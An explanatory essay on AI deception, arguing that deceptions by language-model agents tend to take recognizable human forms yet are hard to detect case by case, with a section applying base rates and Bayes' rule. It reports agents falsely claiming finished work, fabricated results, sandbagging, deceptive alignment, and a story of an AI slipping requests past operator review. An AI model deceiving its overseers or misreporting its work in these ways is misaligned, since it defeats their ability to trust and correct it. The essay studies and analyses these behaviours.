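# Human-style AI deception: recognizing the kind versus detecting the case

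## Two claims about AI deception and the terms they need

AI deception is behaviour by an artificial intelligence system that leads someone to believe something false because the false belief serves one of the system's goals. Most current research on it concerns language models and the agents that companies build on them. A language model is a program that learns to produce text from very large amounts of human writing. An agent is a language model with access to software tools, which let it carry out a task over many steps, such as searching, opening files, running commands and reporting the result to whoever assigned the task.

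A user asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to go through 80 files, flag the problems and fix what it could. The agent reported that it had finished all 80 and supplied a full report, but it had opened only 11. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told this story to *Fortune*, where Nolan (2026) retold it in *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*. The account is therefore second-hand and comes without a log, but there is little doubt that coding agents behave this way. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its own coding agent, Codex, sometimes falsely claimed to have finished very hard or impossible tasks, including one to modify code that did not exist. Employees sometimes do the same when they sign off a stack of files after reading only the first few. In the Claude Code case, a manager who believed the report would wrongly record 69 unopened files as checked.

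Episodes like this invite two claims, which are easy to run together:

- AI deception will be *recognizable in kind*. Once people know the facts, they can say which familiar form the deception took.
- AI deception will be *detectable in the instance*. An overseer can tell, from what is available at the time, that this particular act is deceptive.

The 80-file report is plainly a recognizable kind of deception. Whether the user could have detected it in this case depends on what they could see before looking closer, which Russell's story does not cover.

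It isn't hard to see why people pass from kind to instance. Language models learn from text in which humans lie to one another, so there is some reason to expect human-style lies from them, and humans have long practice with human liars. If AI systems came up with some wholly alien trick, overseers would not know what to look for. If the tricks are old ones, they do. Written out, though, the argument needs a step that its conclusion tends to hide:

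1. AI systems deceive in forms that people already know.
2. Acts of a known form differ visibly from honest behaviour at the time.
3. Therefore overseers will notice particular acts of AI deception.

The middle line is the missing premise, and the argument depends mostly on it. An accountant who has caught padded expense claims before can use that experience because padding leaves visible signs, such as a receipt with no date or a dinner with a client who was abroad that day. Without the receipts, she would still know that people pad their claims, but she couldn't tell which claims they had padded.

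Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, give a definition that shows exactly where the premise has to do its work. They study agents that hide failure from their users, as subordinates sometimes hide it from superiors. Let *g* be the user's goal, τ the full record of what the agent did and observed, and *R* the agent's final report. Let Φ be a judgement of success, which takes the value 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed. The agent deceives the user when

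Φ(*R*, *g*) > Φ(τ, *g*).

Since Φ has only two values, this means the report reads as a success while the record shows a failure. But the user in this set-up never sees τ. An honest report of a finished task also gives Φ(*R*, *g*) = 1, so the user cannot tell the honest report from the deceptive one by the verdict alone. *R* would have to differ in some other way, such as a vague phrase, a missing detail or a suspiciously round number. The missing premise is an assumption that deceptive reports usually contain such a sign and that overseers can notice it.

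Sometimes a report omits the fact that matters. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent repairing Django, a widely used framework for building websites. The agent identified a risk that, for certain kinds of user account, changing a password and then visiting the site from another device could cause a server error instead of logging the user out. Its progress reports did not convey this. Even if the agent did not intend to mislead, a supervisor has no reason to ask about a failure that the reports leave out.

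How far overseers can rely on noticing deception depends on the missing premise. If it holds, people who attentively read what AI systems give them are a real safeguard. Otherwise, they are a safeguard only when something else, such as a log the agent did not write, exposes the deception.

### What counts as deception

Deception is causing someone to hold a false belief because the falsehood serves the deceiver's end. This doesn't require consciousness. Park and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, similarly define it as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. They state explicitly that this does not require AI systems to literally have beliefs and goals. They look for a regular pattern of behaviour that people would treat as deceptive if a human showed it. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) use mental terms in the same way in *Agents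 of Chaos*, a study in which twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to trip up working agents. When they write that an agent "believed" something, they mean its observable behaviour and its own reports.

The word "because" in the definition shuts a good deal out. A chatbot that invents a plausible but non-existent book has produced a falsehood, and Park and colleagues do not count this as deception, since nothing in it amounts to systematic manipulation of anyone. Nor do they count a fake video that a person makes with AI tools. (The person may well be deceiving someone. The tool is not.)

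In practice, researchers have to find stand-ins for that "because". One way is to rule out ignorance. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a set of test tasks for agents, puts the relevant facts in the agent's input. For example, a tool returns a message that the requested file does not exist. If the agent then claims to have downloaded the file, it has misrepresented what was in its input. Guo and colleagues found similar traces in their agents' logs. In one task, an agent looked for the dose of a drug, logged that it had found none, and then gave the user a specific dose with a plausible explanation.

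Ruling out ignorance does not establish the purpose of the falsehood. Guo and colleagues suggest that such reports can arise without any explicit objective to deceive, because training favours complete-looking answers and agents treat error messages as minor glitches. Their definition therefore requires only that the report differ from the record. A stricter reader would also want evidence that the false belief served some purpose for the agent, and would leave a few of these cases undecided, probably including the 80 files. Disclosure does separate cases clearly, since Guo and colleagues classed the behaviour as honest when an agent made up a file but said that the contents were synthetic.

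### Forms, cases and overseers

A *form* of deception is a general pattern, such as flattery, a false identity, feigned inability, or claiming to have finished work one has not done. A *case* is one act of deception by one deceiver at one time.

CICERO, an AI system that Meta built to play the negotiation game Diplomacy, provides an example of both a form of deception and a case of it. Park and colleagues recount that its infrastructure failed during a game, taking it offline for ten minutes. When it returned, a human player asked where it had been, and CICERO answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. The form is a made-up excuse that relies on a false identity, which is easy to recognize for anyone who knows that CICERO is a program. The case is the particular message CICERO sent in that game, to a player who may not have known this. Human players do take calls from their girlfriends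 during games, and those who truthfully say so send much the same message.

An *overseer* is a person, team or automated monitor responsible for noticing when an AI system deceives. Examples include a developer who reads an agent's report before accepting its code, and a second language model that reads the agent's logs and raises an alarm. These two overseers may see very different things, so calling deception "detectable" requires specifying who could detect it and from what evidence.

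### Hits, false alarms and base rates

The *hit rate* is the share of deceptive cases that an overseer judges deceptive. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of honest cases that the overseer judges deceptive. The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are deceptive.

A hit rate means little without the false-alarm rate. An overseer who calls every report a lie has a hit rate of 100%, but her false-alarm rate is also 100%, so her verdicts are useless. Comparing the two rates also lets an experiment test the missing premise. If deceptive reports look just like honest ones to an overseer, she will flag both equally often, and becoming more suspicious will raise both rates together. Her hit rate can exceed her false-alarm rate only if she can see and use some difference between the deceptive and honest cases, whether in the report or in another record.

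The base rate affects how likely an alarm is to be correct. Suppose 50 of 1,000 reports are deceptive, a base rate of 5%, and the overseer has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. She flags 40 of the 50 deceptive reports and 95 of the 950 honest ones, so 40 of her 135 alarms, or about 30%, are correct. That may be good enough if checking an alarm takes a minute. But it is a poor basis for accusing anyone, and an overseer who finds that seven in ten alarms are false may stop checking them.

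### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

Deceptive behaviour might come from either of two stages of training. In *pretraining*, the first stage, a language model learns to predict text written mostly by humans. In *reinforcement learning*, which comes later, the model produces some behaviour, a person or an automated system scores it, and training strengthens behaviour that scores highly.

The scorer rewards what it can observe, which may not be what the developers wanted. Aditya Singhal, an applied scientist at Amazon, gave Nolan an example. The people who graded models' answers tended to prefer longer ones, which looked more thorough, so models learned to write longer answers. In the same way, a scorer that cannot tell a finished task from a convincing claim to have finished it will reward both.

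### Deceptive AI and deceptively aligned AI

Much of what AI systems get wrong is everyday falsehood, and the simplest kind is error. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, collected real conversations in which a developer challenged an agent's report and the agent then admitted the problem. In one, the agent merged some code, ran 225 tests successfully, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the code to the wrong place, so the requested change never arrived. After the developer objected, the agent tried again, failed again, and only then worked out where the code had gone. This looks far more like a mistake than a lie. Yang and colleagues call a claim *unfaithful* if it is false or unsupported by the agent's own records, whatever the agent's purpose.

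Flattery is harder to classify. Chatbots tend to agree with the person they are talking to, which researchers call sycophancy, and Park and colleagues treat this as a type of deception. In *Deceptive AI ≠ Deceptively-aligned AI*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes defines deception more narrowly, as an AI *knowingly* giving a human false or misleading information. By this definition, flattery is deception only if the system has the truth available and asserts something else anyway. Byrnes was unsure whether the models of the time could do that, or whether their flattery was in some sense sincere.

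Overselling is a related term. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* criticizes AI systems for downplaying problems, stopping early and claiming to have finished when they clearly have not. The essay calls this misalignment in a "mundane behavioral sense". Misalignment is the general word for a gap between what a system does and what its makers or users intended. Here it describes how the systems behave, whether or not they have a long-range plan.

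People most fear a concealed plan of that sort, and Byrnes mainly wants to distinguish it from deception in general. He uses *deceptive alignment* to mean a particular scenario during training. The system understands its own situation and has an aim that its developers don't know about. It behaves well to create the impression that training is going well, either so that training won't change the aim or so that the developers will release the system into the world, where it can act on the aim.

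His example of an AI that is deceptive but not deceptively aligned is one that is given a real bank account and trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward whenever the balance goes up and a penalty whenever it goes down. In the example, the training works so well that the AI begins to trick strangers into wiring it money by sending them fraudulent emails, each tailored to its target and full of deliberate lies. The AI need not know that it is an AI, that anyone is training it, or that anyone is watching, just as a human fraudster need not know neuroscience. It doesn't hide its goal from its trainers, since they rewarded it for gaining money.

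Byrnes reports that estimates of how likely deceptive alignment is by default range from under 1%, to roughly 25%, to "likely", and he declines to take a side. He thinks the case for expecting *some* deception from powerful AI systems, unless developers take specific steps against it, is much simpler and stronger. Someone persuaded that deceptive alignment is improbable has therefore learned little about whether an agent will lie about 80 files.

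Some readers draw the boundary of deceptive alignment differently from Byrnes. One replied that most worries about it cover any action that helps a system gain power later, even if the action does not raise its reward in training. For example, the system might behave well on a test whose results its developers will not use for training, or deliberately do badly at a task they are training it on, even though this lowers its reward. Another reader preferred to use the term for any deception of operators about a system's intentions, whenever it happens. This broader sense is probably the useful one for an overseer, because it picks out the lies that are hardest to check. An overseer can check a false claim about 80 files against a list of the files the agent opened, but has no such list for a false claim about what a system is aiming at.

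## Why AI deception is expected to take human forms

The claim that AI systems deceive in forms people already know is supported by an argument as well as a handful of familiar-looking cases. Language models learn about deceit from people, and *Interpreting the Learning of Deceit* (Dearnaley, 2023) argues that later training will make use of what they learned instead of producing new forms of deceit. It was posted on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. Research on how models play characters has since added evidence for the argument.

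### Borrowed deceit

A large language model is trained on many millions of lies in pretraining, and a simple request can be enough to make it use what it learned from them. When Dearnaley asked ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo to lie about where the Eiffel Tower is, it put the tower in the heart of Antarctica, surrounded by penguins. He suspects that its honesty training contributed to such a poor lie. A *base model*, which has only been through pretraining, will often write a lie without being asked to, if it is given the opening of a text in which a person would probably lie next.

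Keeping up a deception is harder than telling a single lie. A liar has to find a plausible story, which usually means working out what the victim is thinking, and then keep it consistent without losing track of the truth. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) summarizes psychological research finding that lying takes more mental effort than telling the truth, because people have to make something up and hold back whatever conflicts with it.

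Dearnaley argues that during pretraining, a model can learn a skill as complicated as deception only from examples. Training corrects the model after every fragment of text it predicts, weakening whatever in the network made the prediction worse. A partly formed scheme for seeming to do one thing while doing another would make predictions less accurate from the start, so training would gradually remove it before it worked. The model does learn to reproduce human lies, because doing so improves its predictions.

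Reinforcement learning is less exacting, because scores are sparse and don't show which part of the behaviour earned them. Training can therefore reinforce a deceitful habit after some successes and penalize other behaviour for the failures. Suppose that a model's raters are badly paid and in a hurry, and that a little subtle flattery raises the average score. The model already has a good working knowledge of flattery, candour, honesty and deceit, so it only has to connect these abilities to flatter its raters while appearing honest. To build the same abilities from nothing, it would have to pass through many clumsy versions, each scoring well enough to be kept. Dearnaley thinks it far more likely that training will draw on the existing abilities. He allows that a model might occasionally reinvent deceit, but expects this to be slower and, at first, easier to catch.

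The argument is about which methods a deceiver would use if reinforcement learning produced one, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning will do so. Its appeal to complexity also implies, as Dearnaley recognizes, that the human examples that make AI deception more familiar make it more likely too. Training tends to find simple solutions before complicated ones, which would normally make deceit less likely, but most of that protection is gone once pretraining has supplied the complicated parts.

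The argument is weakest for small lies, since a lie like "Done" is simple to say. One commenter on *Interpreting the Learning of Deceit* points out that answering a yes-no question falsely takes little more than flipping the true answer. Reinforcement learning could teach an agent to report success whatever happened, without drawing on anything the model had learned about liars. The agent that opened 11 of 80 files may have been reporting success in this way. People would still recognize what it did, which suggests that "the same form" can mean more than one thing.

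### Tactic, wording and mechanism

Two deceptions share a *tactic* when they work on the victim in the same way, for example by hiding a commission. They share *wording* when their sentences are alike, and a *mechanism* when the same internal process produces them. For a language model, a shared mechanism would mean that its internal activity when it tells a lie of its own resembles its activity when it writes a lie for a human character.

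The evidence is best for tactics. Pham (2025), in *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions*, had pairs of language models play two games. In one, a model plays Maya, a restaurant consultant advising a tourist who wants authentic food. Maya knows which restaurant is authentic, but she earns a 20% commission if the tourist goes to the other one. In the second game, a model plays a misaligned AI system that another model is evaluating for safety, and it can either confess or deceive. All four models tested chose to deceive the evaluator every time, even when not told to scheme. In the restaurant game the rate of deception varied considerably, reaching 85% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when the tourist trusted Maya fully and both could see their past consultations. The models planned to hide the commission, pose as neutral advisers and talk down the authentic restaurant if the tourist showed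 interest in it, as a human adviser on commission might.

Some of that familiarity comes from the experiment's design, though. A player with a commission is bound to hide the commission if it hides anything. Pham also had another model count ten listed tactics in the players' written reasoning, so any other tactic would have gone uncounted. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) cites a less scripted example, in which Claude Opus 4.6 ran a simulated vending business. It falsely promised refunds, invented quotes from competitors, colluded on prices and misdirected suppliers, much as a dishonest shopkeeper would.

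There is much less reason to expect human wording. *Post-training*, the training that follows pretraining, gives models a style of their own. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compares base and post-trained models' continuations of the same openings by measuring how much of the text matches a large body of human writing word for word. It reports that post-training makes models' text less like human text, because developers train on examples that raters like, which tend to be polished and neatly structured. Even a perfect copy of human wording might not help an overseer much. According to *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025), the verbal cues to human lies vary considerably and carry over poorly from one subject to another.

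Results are mixed on whether playing a liar and actually lying share a mechanism. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, had models play deceptive and honest characters. They averaged the model's internal activity over each group and subtracted the honest average from the deceptive one. A response scores high if the activity behind it lies far along the resulting direction. If the mechanism is shared, lies from quite different settings should score higher than honest answers. On three of four models, the direction picked out such lies better than detectors trained on a single set of lies, but it failed on the fourth, Qwen.

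Feigned ignorance was an exception. When a model falsely denied knowing an answer, its score depended mostly on the wording of the denial. For one model, Llama, Al Zami and colleagues could compare 78 lies with 112 honest denials, all worded "I do not know the answer." At the middle layer, the role-play directions were no better than random directions at telling these apart. Role-playing a liar and actually lying therefore seem to have something in common within a model, but it does not extend reliably to every lie.

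Dearnaley expects training to reuse machinery inside the model that was learned from human liars. That machinery will tend to produce the tactics human liars use, though the wording may not be familiar, because later training can restyle the sentences without changing the trick. The claim about tactics could hold even if the argument about reuse is wrong, because there are only so many ways to hide a commission, and a system that had never read human text might still find one of them.

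### Models as characters learned from text

The reuse of deceit fits naturally into a broader account given in *The Persona Selection Model*, a long essay from Anthropic (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026). The essay compares a pretrained model to an author. In one of its example stories, Linda asks an ex-colleague, David, to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself, and David writes a lukewarm reference. A model can't continue such a story well without keeping track of what each character wants and believes. Pretraining therefore teaches it to simulate many characters, or *personas*. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, the character users talk to.

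*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) presents a version of this idea, without claiming the idea as original. In this version, the assistant is a patchwork of fragments from many speakers and inherits its values from whatever those fragments contain.

Marks and his co-authors predict that a model will represent the Assistant's deception much as it represents deceptive people in its training text. They also expect dangerous behaviour to come from recognizable traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. Most of their evidence concerns their general account, of which deception is one application.

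Part of that evidence is how narrow training spreads. Models trained to write insecure code in answer to ordinary programming requests have later expressed a wish to harm people. This is easier to explain if training has shifted the model's picture of the Assistant towards the kind of person who would sabotage a customer's software than if the model has only learned something about code. A comparison that keeps the code the same but changes the request makes this explanation persuasive. When users in the training examples explicitly ask for insecure code, writing it is no longer a sign of malice, and the broad misalignment doesn't appear.

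Models can also respond as if they were human. A Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Some of the characters that models borrow are AIs. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about not revealing its secret goal, the model completed the sentence with making paperclips, the stock example of a dangerous AI goal. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training rewarded an interest in paperclips. The model most likely picked it up from human writing about AI, so the familiar forms of deception include those that people have imagined for machines.

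Some support also comes from inside the models. In GPT-4o, researchers found a pattern of activity that strongly controls the spread of misalignment after narrow training, and the same pattern responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) maps the activity of models as they play different characters and finds that it varies mainly along a line running roughly from the Assistant to the other characters. According to Marks and colleagues, the same line exists in the corresponding base models, where it seems to represent helpful human characters, so post-training apparently didn't have to create it.

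An experiment in *Story Imprinting* (2026) comes closest to deception. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for advice. In 100 of the stories, the person seeking help insults the helper, who stays friendly but then gives subtly harmful advice. The researchers then had an automated user discuss different problems with the model, such as a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping. When the user became insulting midway, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations. It never did when the user stayed polite. GPT-4.1 trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice to insulting users 0.9% of the time.

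So a model can learn covert revenge from a fairly small number of stories about people. This result came from extra training on stories written for the purpose, and it falls far short of showing that a particular lie by a commercial assistant came from particular novels. The stories contained no AI characters, and *Story Imprinting* notes that this may conflict with the persona selection model. On its face, a story about a vindictive human friend is not evidence about the Assistant. A character's resemblance to the Assistant seems to matter, since in other tests the model took on the quirks of helpful characters more often than those of dismissive ones. If the same holds for deceit, stories about decent, competent people who quietly do harm are more worrying than stories about obvious villains.

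Marks and colleagues acknowledge that their account might fall short. Patterns a model keeps from pretraining may be easier for researchers to interpret than patterns it acquires later. If so, researchers doing interpretability work will find mostly reused patterns, and the account will look better than it is.

They also describe how a model might deceive without playing a liar. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play an Alice who feigns ignorance, or it could switch to Bob, who really doesn't know, whenever the Olympics come up. The user gets the same false impression either way. The tactic is old, but in the second version there is no lying character to find inside the model. This may be part of why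 feigned ignorance is so hard to identify in a model's activity, a possibility Al Zami and colleagues cite themselves.

### Where the human examples might run out

Learning to predict human text does not limit a model to human ability. The person who wrote out a solution to 347 × 28 may have used a calculator, but a model predicting the next line has to work out the answer by itself. A novelist knows from the start who the murderer is, while a model reading the first half has to infer it from the clues. A good enough predictor might come to judge what a given reader will believe better than any of the writers it learned from. This seems right, and it is consistent with the claim that AI deception will use human tactics, but it means we can't assume that a model will use those tactics only as well as humans do.

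Reinforcement learning is a bigger problem, because it can reward behaviour that no human ever showed. Marks and colleagues point out that networks starting from random settings have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go without learning from any human games, so their strategies did not come from imitating people. Language models start from pretraining instead, and how much later training adds is an open question. The evidence that Marks and colleagues cite is mixed. Language models struggle to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining data, but small pretrained models trained on difficult chess puzzles do seem to acquire abilities from scratch.

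Even when training could invent new mechanisms, reusing existing ones is expected to be easier. Marks and colleagues compare this to evolution, which adapted one ancestral forelimb into several different limbs rather than growing a second design beside it. Studies that compare models before and after post-training find that most internal features carry over, and in one study fewer than 1% were new. But a reused part can change a great deal. A commenter on *The Persona Selection Model* forecasts instead that scaled-up reinforcement learning will distort the existing persona rather than switch to another one. Deceit that began as an imitation of people could then become less human-like. The title of a paper by Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, describes a general drift of this kind.

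The form AI deception takes probably depends a good deal on whom or what the system has to fool. Human tricks evolved to work on humans, so when a person scores the model's output, training will reward flattery and false confidence, and the model has many examples of both to draw on. If the scorer is a program, training will reward whatever gets past it. Researchers have already used automated search to find near-gibberish strings that make language models comply with harmful requests. Nobody trained an agent to deceive in those experiments, but they show that what works on a machine can look nothing like the tricks people use on each other.

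Nate Soares, an AI alignment researcher, disputes the mechanism behind the claim. His essay *Deep Deceptiveness* describes a fictional AI system that sends experiments to a biology lab. Its developers have trained it to break off any thought about deceiving people, or even about people reviewing its work. The system notices that long instructions cause long delays, but it cannot think about the reason, which is that the operators stop to inspect the instructions.

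Instead it does what it does with any obstacle:

1. It studies the pattern and finds that delays depend on length, novelty and something to do with the operators. At this point its thoughts begin to break off.
2. A part of the system that watches for stalled work tries a general-purpose method, which is to translate a stuck problem into an abstract one and solve it there.
3. The lab becomes a network of points and weighted links. Some of the points are operators, and the weights reflect how carefully each one checks.
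4. A search through the network finds a solution: wait for a certain weekday, and send the long request after a dozen or so small ones.

The instructions get past the operators, even though none of the system's thoughts were about deceiving anyone. Soares argues that deception's usefulness is a fact about the situation, and that a system good at exploiting useful facts can arrive at deception by many routes. Developers can train a system to avoid openly deceptive thoughts with little loss of capability, but training it not to look at problems from a new angle would make it far less capable.

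Soares calls his story fanciful and expects real systems to reason in weirder, more alien ways. Mark Xu, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, asked why the nearest way around the block would be a translation into graphs rather than something far more mundane, and Soares granted that this was a fair question. The story is also not experimental evidence, and it requires a system that is both very general and heavily trained against deceptive thoughts. If the story is right, though, Dearnaley's expectation is wrong about the mechanism, because the system builds its deception from harmless general skills and borrows nothing from human liars. The tactic would still be familiar, since an employee with a dubious invoice might slip it in behind a run of routine ones on a day when the careful manager is away.

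Another difficulty is that people compile the record of cases, and they are more likely to notice kinds of deception they already know. Suppose that AI systems commit 100 deceptions, 60 in familiar human forms and 40 in unfamiliar ones, and that people notice half of the familiar ones but only one in twenty of the others. The record will then contain 30 familiar cases and 2 unfamiliar ones, so about 94% of known cases will look human, although the true share is 60%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The best remedy is to look for deception without relying on anyone's suspicion, for instance by comparing every report with the log of what the agent did. Such searches have mostly found familiar forms of deception, such as invented files and false claims of success. But people also designed the tasks, usually with some form of deception in mind.

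### Reading human motives into transcripts

People may also see human deceit where there is none. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, compares research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. When the chimpanzee Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and many people took this as proof that she was composing phrases. The excitement lasted until the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and tallied all the exchanges between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and the trainers. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without knowing it, and that Nim's longest "sentence", 16 signs, was a jumble of repeated requests for an orange.

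Summerfield and his co-authors argue that much of the work on scheming relies on anecdotes, lacks control conditions, rests on unclear theory, and credits models with human intentions. In one study of models playing chess against a strong program, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board position in 74% of games, which Summerfield and his co-authors accept as cheating. But the study's definition of a hack also included unexpected moves, because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, though it might equally have been playing badly. In a study of *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance, researchers had told the models to give wrong answers, so the result mainly shows that models follow instructions. The well-known story of GPT-4 posing as a blind person to get a worker's help omits that a researcher had suggested the website and did the browsing.

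This matters for the first claim because "recognizable in kind" could become too easy to satisfy. If observers can find a human motive in almost any transcript, they learn little about the system by finding one. In *Story Imprinting*, for example, another model, Kimi-K2.6, sometimes gave harmful advice after an insult even without training on the sabotage stories. This looks like spite, but when the researchers read some of the transcripts, the model seemed to have taken the insult as a rejection of its earlier, safe advice and reversed itself to please the user. Both motives are human, but only spite would make the advice sabotage. Without the untrained model for comparison, the researchers might have attributed all the harmful advice to the stories.

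Like proponents of the persona view, Summerfield and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that models can copy and generalize the schemes people describe in training data. The two sides disagree about what a human-looking performance reveals. Summerfield and colleagues argue that an actor who plays a gangster convincingly has shown nothing about how he behaves offstage, and that a model that blackmails someone in a contrived scenario has likewise shown little about what it would do elsewhere. Marks and colleagues reply, in effect, that the Assistant is on stage in nearly every conversation, so its character is the thing to study. Researchers can settle this by checking whether a trait carries over from one setting to another. The insulted model's trait carried over from stories to advice on twelve new problems, but many of the single dramatic transcripts that people share have never been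 tested this way.

### Which systems the claim fits

AI deception is most likely to follow familiar human tactics when the system owes most of its abilities to human text and deceives people in ordinary language over more than a sentence or two. Chatbots and many of the agents now in use fit this description. Once the facts are known, a deception by one of these systems is more likely than not to be a kind that people already have a name for. It is much less certain that the model arrived at the deception the way a human liar would, and there is little reason to expect the model to sound like a human liar.

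Confidence that AI deception will take human forms should fall as reinforcement learning makes up more of training, particularly when programs do the scoring. Marks and colleagues expect that very large amounts of post-training will give models more opportunity to develop goals and strategies outside any persona. They suggest that human characters might stop being a convenient starting point for systems that handle industrial sensors or genomic data, or that run machinery in hundreds of factories. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, but they did not find that their account had become a worse guide to model behavior, though they describe this as an intuitive impression.

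The argument that AI systems learn human forms of deception from human writing does not apply to a system trained by reinforcement learning alone, with no human text. Such a system might still bluff, because bluffing works in many games, and people would recognize the bluff once they saw what the system had been hiding.

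## Why knowing a form of deception does not identify a case of it

Even if AI systems mostly deceive in ways people already know, an overseer who knows all of those ways can still miss a particular lie. The lie may look like honest behaviour, she may read the AI's report without asking whether it is true, or she may not see the evidence that would settle the question.

All of these obstacles can arise with one short report. For example, an agent might write "Done, all tests pass" without having run any tests. An honest agent whose tests had passed would write the same words, the user is already thinking about the next task, and nobody opens the log that would show no tests were run.

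### When honest behaviour looks the same

A polygraph, popularly called a lie detector, records bodily responses while someone answers questions. A liar who fears exposure may respond strongly to a question about the crime, but so may an honest suspect who fears a false accusation, as the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) points out. Because fear can cause the response in both cases, a strong response does not show that the person is lying.

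Lies can also pass because they read like honest accounts. For *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, researchers had a language model classify texts as deceptive or truthful and explain its verdicts. When the model passed a deceptive text, its commonest explanations included an honest tone, expressions of emotion, and consistency. When it wrongly accused a truthful text, it often pointed to incorrect facts or, in one collection of texts, to contradictions in the story. Both habits sound reasonable. But honest people get facts wrong and muddle their timelines, while a careful liar checks the story for exactly those slips. (A model's explanation may not be what actually produced its verdict, so the explanations are weaker evidence than the errors.)

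Cues to lying also vary between people, situations and even messages from the same person, as Levine (2019) argues in *Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical That Indirect or Unconscious Lie Detection*. A cue can therefore be useful in hindsight, but nobody can know in advance which one will work for a particular speaker and message. Someone who watches a recorded interview after the confession will find the long pause before one answer damning, though a viewer who saw it beforehand may have noticed six long pauses and made nothing of them. The later viewer notices that one pause because they know about the confession, but feels that they could have recognized the lie at the time.

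### When nobody is asking

People mostly don't check whether what they hear is true. According to Levine's (2014) truth-default theory, they presume that what others tell them is basically honest, and begin to doubt it only when something triggers suspicion. Levine considers this presumption useful because it makes communication efficient. Clare (2019), in *Documenting the Truth-Default*, likewise reports that people seldom assess truthfulness without a prompt.

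An overseer could know every form of deception and never think to apply that knowledge. *Automated Trust* (Levine, 2026) begins with students who used references that an AI system had made up. This was probably an error rather than deception, but the students were in the same position as a deceived user. They may well have known that chatbots invent references. Looking up a reference takes only a minute, but people won't do it unless they wonder whether the reference exists.

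The psychologist Street disputes the idea that people believe others by default. In his Adaptive Lie Detector account, people make informed use of context because behaviour provides so few clues to deception. Believing a report would then be sensible when most reports are true. If Levine is right, prompting an overseer to consider deception should make her think about a possibility she had been ignoring, whereas if Street is right, she needs better evidence more than a prompt. On either account, she is likely to miss a lie that resembles the true reports she usually receives.

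### When the evidence is somewhere else

According to Levine, people discover most lies outside the laboratory afterwards, through evidence other than the liar's behavior. If an overseer never gets that evidence, knowing the form of deception may not help them detect a case of it at all.

Goyal, Cen and Ho tested this in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026). They trained 1,500 small classifiers, which sort inputs into two classes, and simulated a dishonest developer. When an auditor asked for a classifier's answer on one input, the developer sometimes returned the classifier's answer on a different input. Another small program, the detector, tried to pick out the manipulated answers. It had been trained to spot this one trick, using labelled answers that were half honest and half manipulated.

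Goyal and colleagues scored detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Detectors given only the query and the classifier's yes-or-no answer stayed at about 0.50, regardless of their size or how many examples they trained on, because the answer alone doesn't reveal which input produced it. Adding the numerical score behind the answer raised AUROC by 0.08 on average. Adding the internal layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06, and adding the layer nearest the input raised it by another 0.05.

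This trick was artificial, designed to make the false answers plausible, and small classifiers are very different from chatbots. In another of their experiments, detectors that read only the text of an exchange did much better at spotting lies that language models had been instructed to tell, scoring between 0.78 and 0.91 depending on the model. So the text sometimes contains strong evidence of a lie, but an overseer can't assume in advance that it will or won't.

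Access to evidence is also a practical problem. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, they were limited to seven questions agreed beforehand and could not query the main model involved.

### From "liars do this" to "this is a lie"

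To know a form of deception is to know what deceivers tend to do. An overseer needs to know something else, namely how likely it is that someone who does this is deceiving. Bayes' rule connects the two. Let *D* mean that a statement is deceptive, *H* that it is honest, and *S* that it looks deceptive. Then

P(*D* | *S*) = P(*S* | *D*) P(*D*) / [P(*S* | *D*) P(*D*) + P(*S* | *H*) P(*H*)].

The left side is the probability that a statement is deceptive, given that it looks deceptive. On the right, P(*S* | *D*) is the hit rate, P(*S* | *H*) is the false-alarm rate and P(*D*) is the base rate. The numerator covers lies that look deceptive, while the denominator covers everything that looks deceptive, including truths.

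It is often easier to use with odds:

odds of deception after a flag = odds before it × (hit rate / false-alarm rate).

The fraction in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more likely a flag is for a lie than for a truth. Experience with a form of deception mainly informs the hit rate. Someone who has studied con artists may know that 90% of them flatter their victims. But if 90% of honest salespeople also flatter their customers, the ratio is 1, and flattery does not change the odds.

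### The most any detector can achieve

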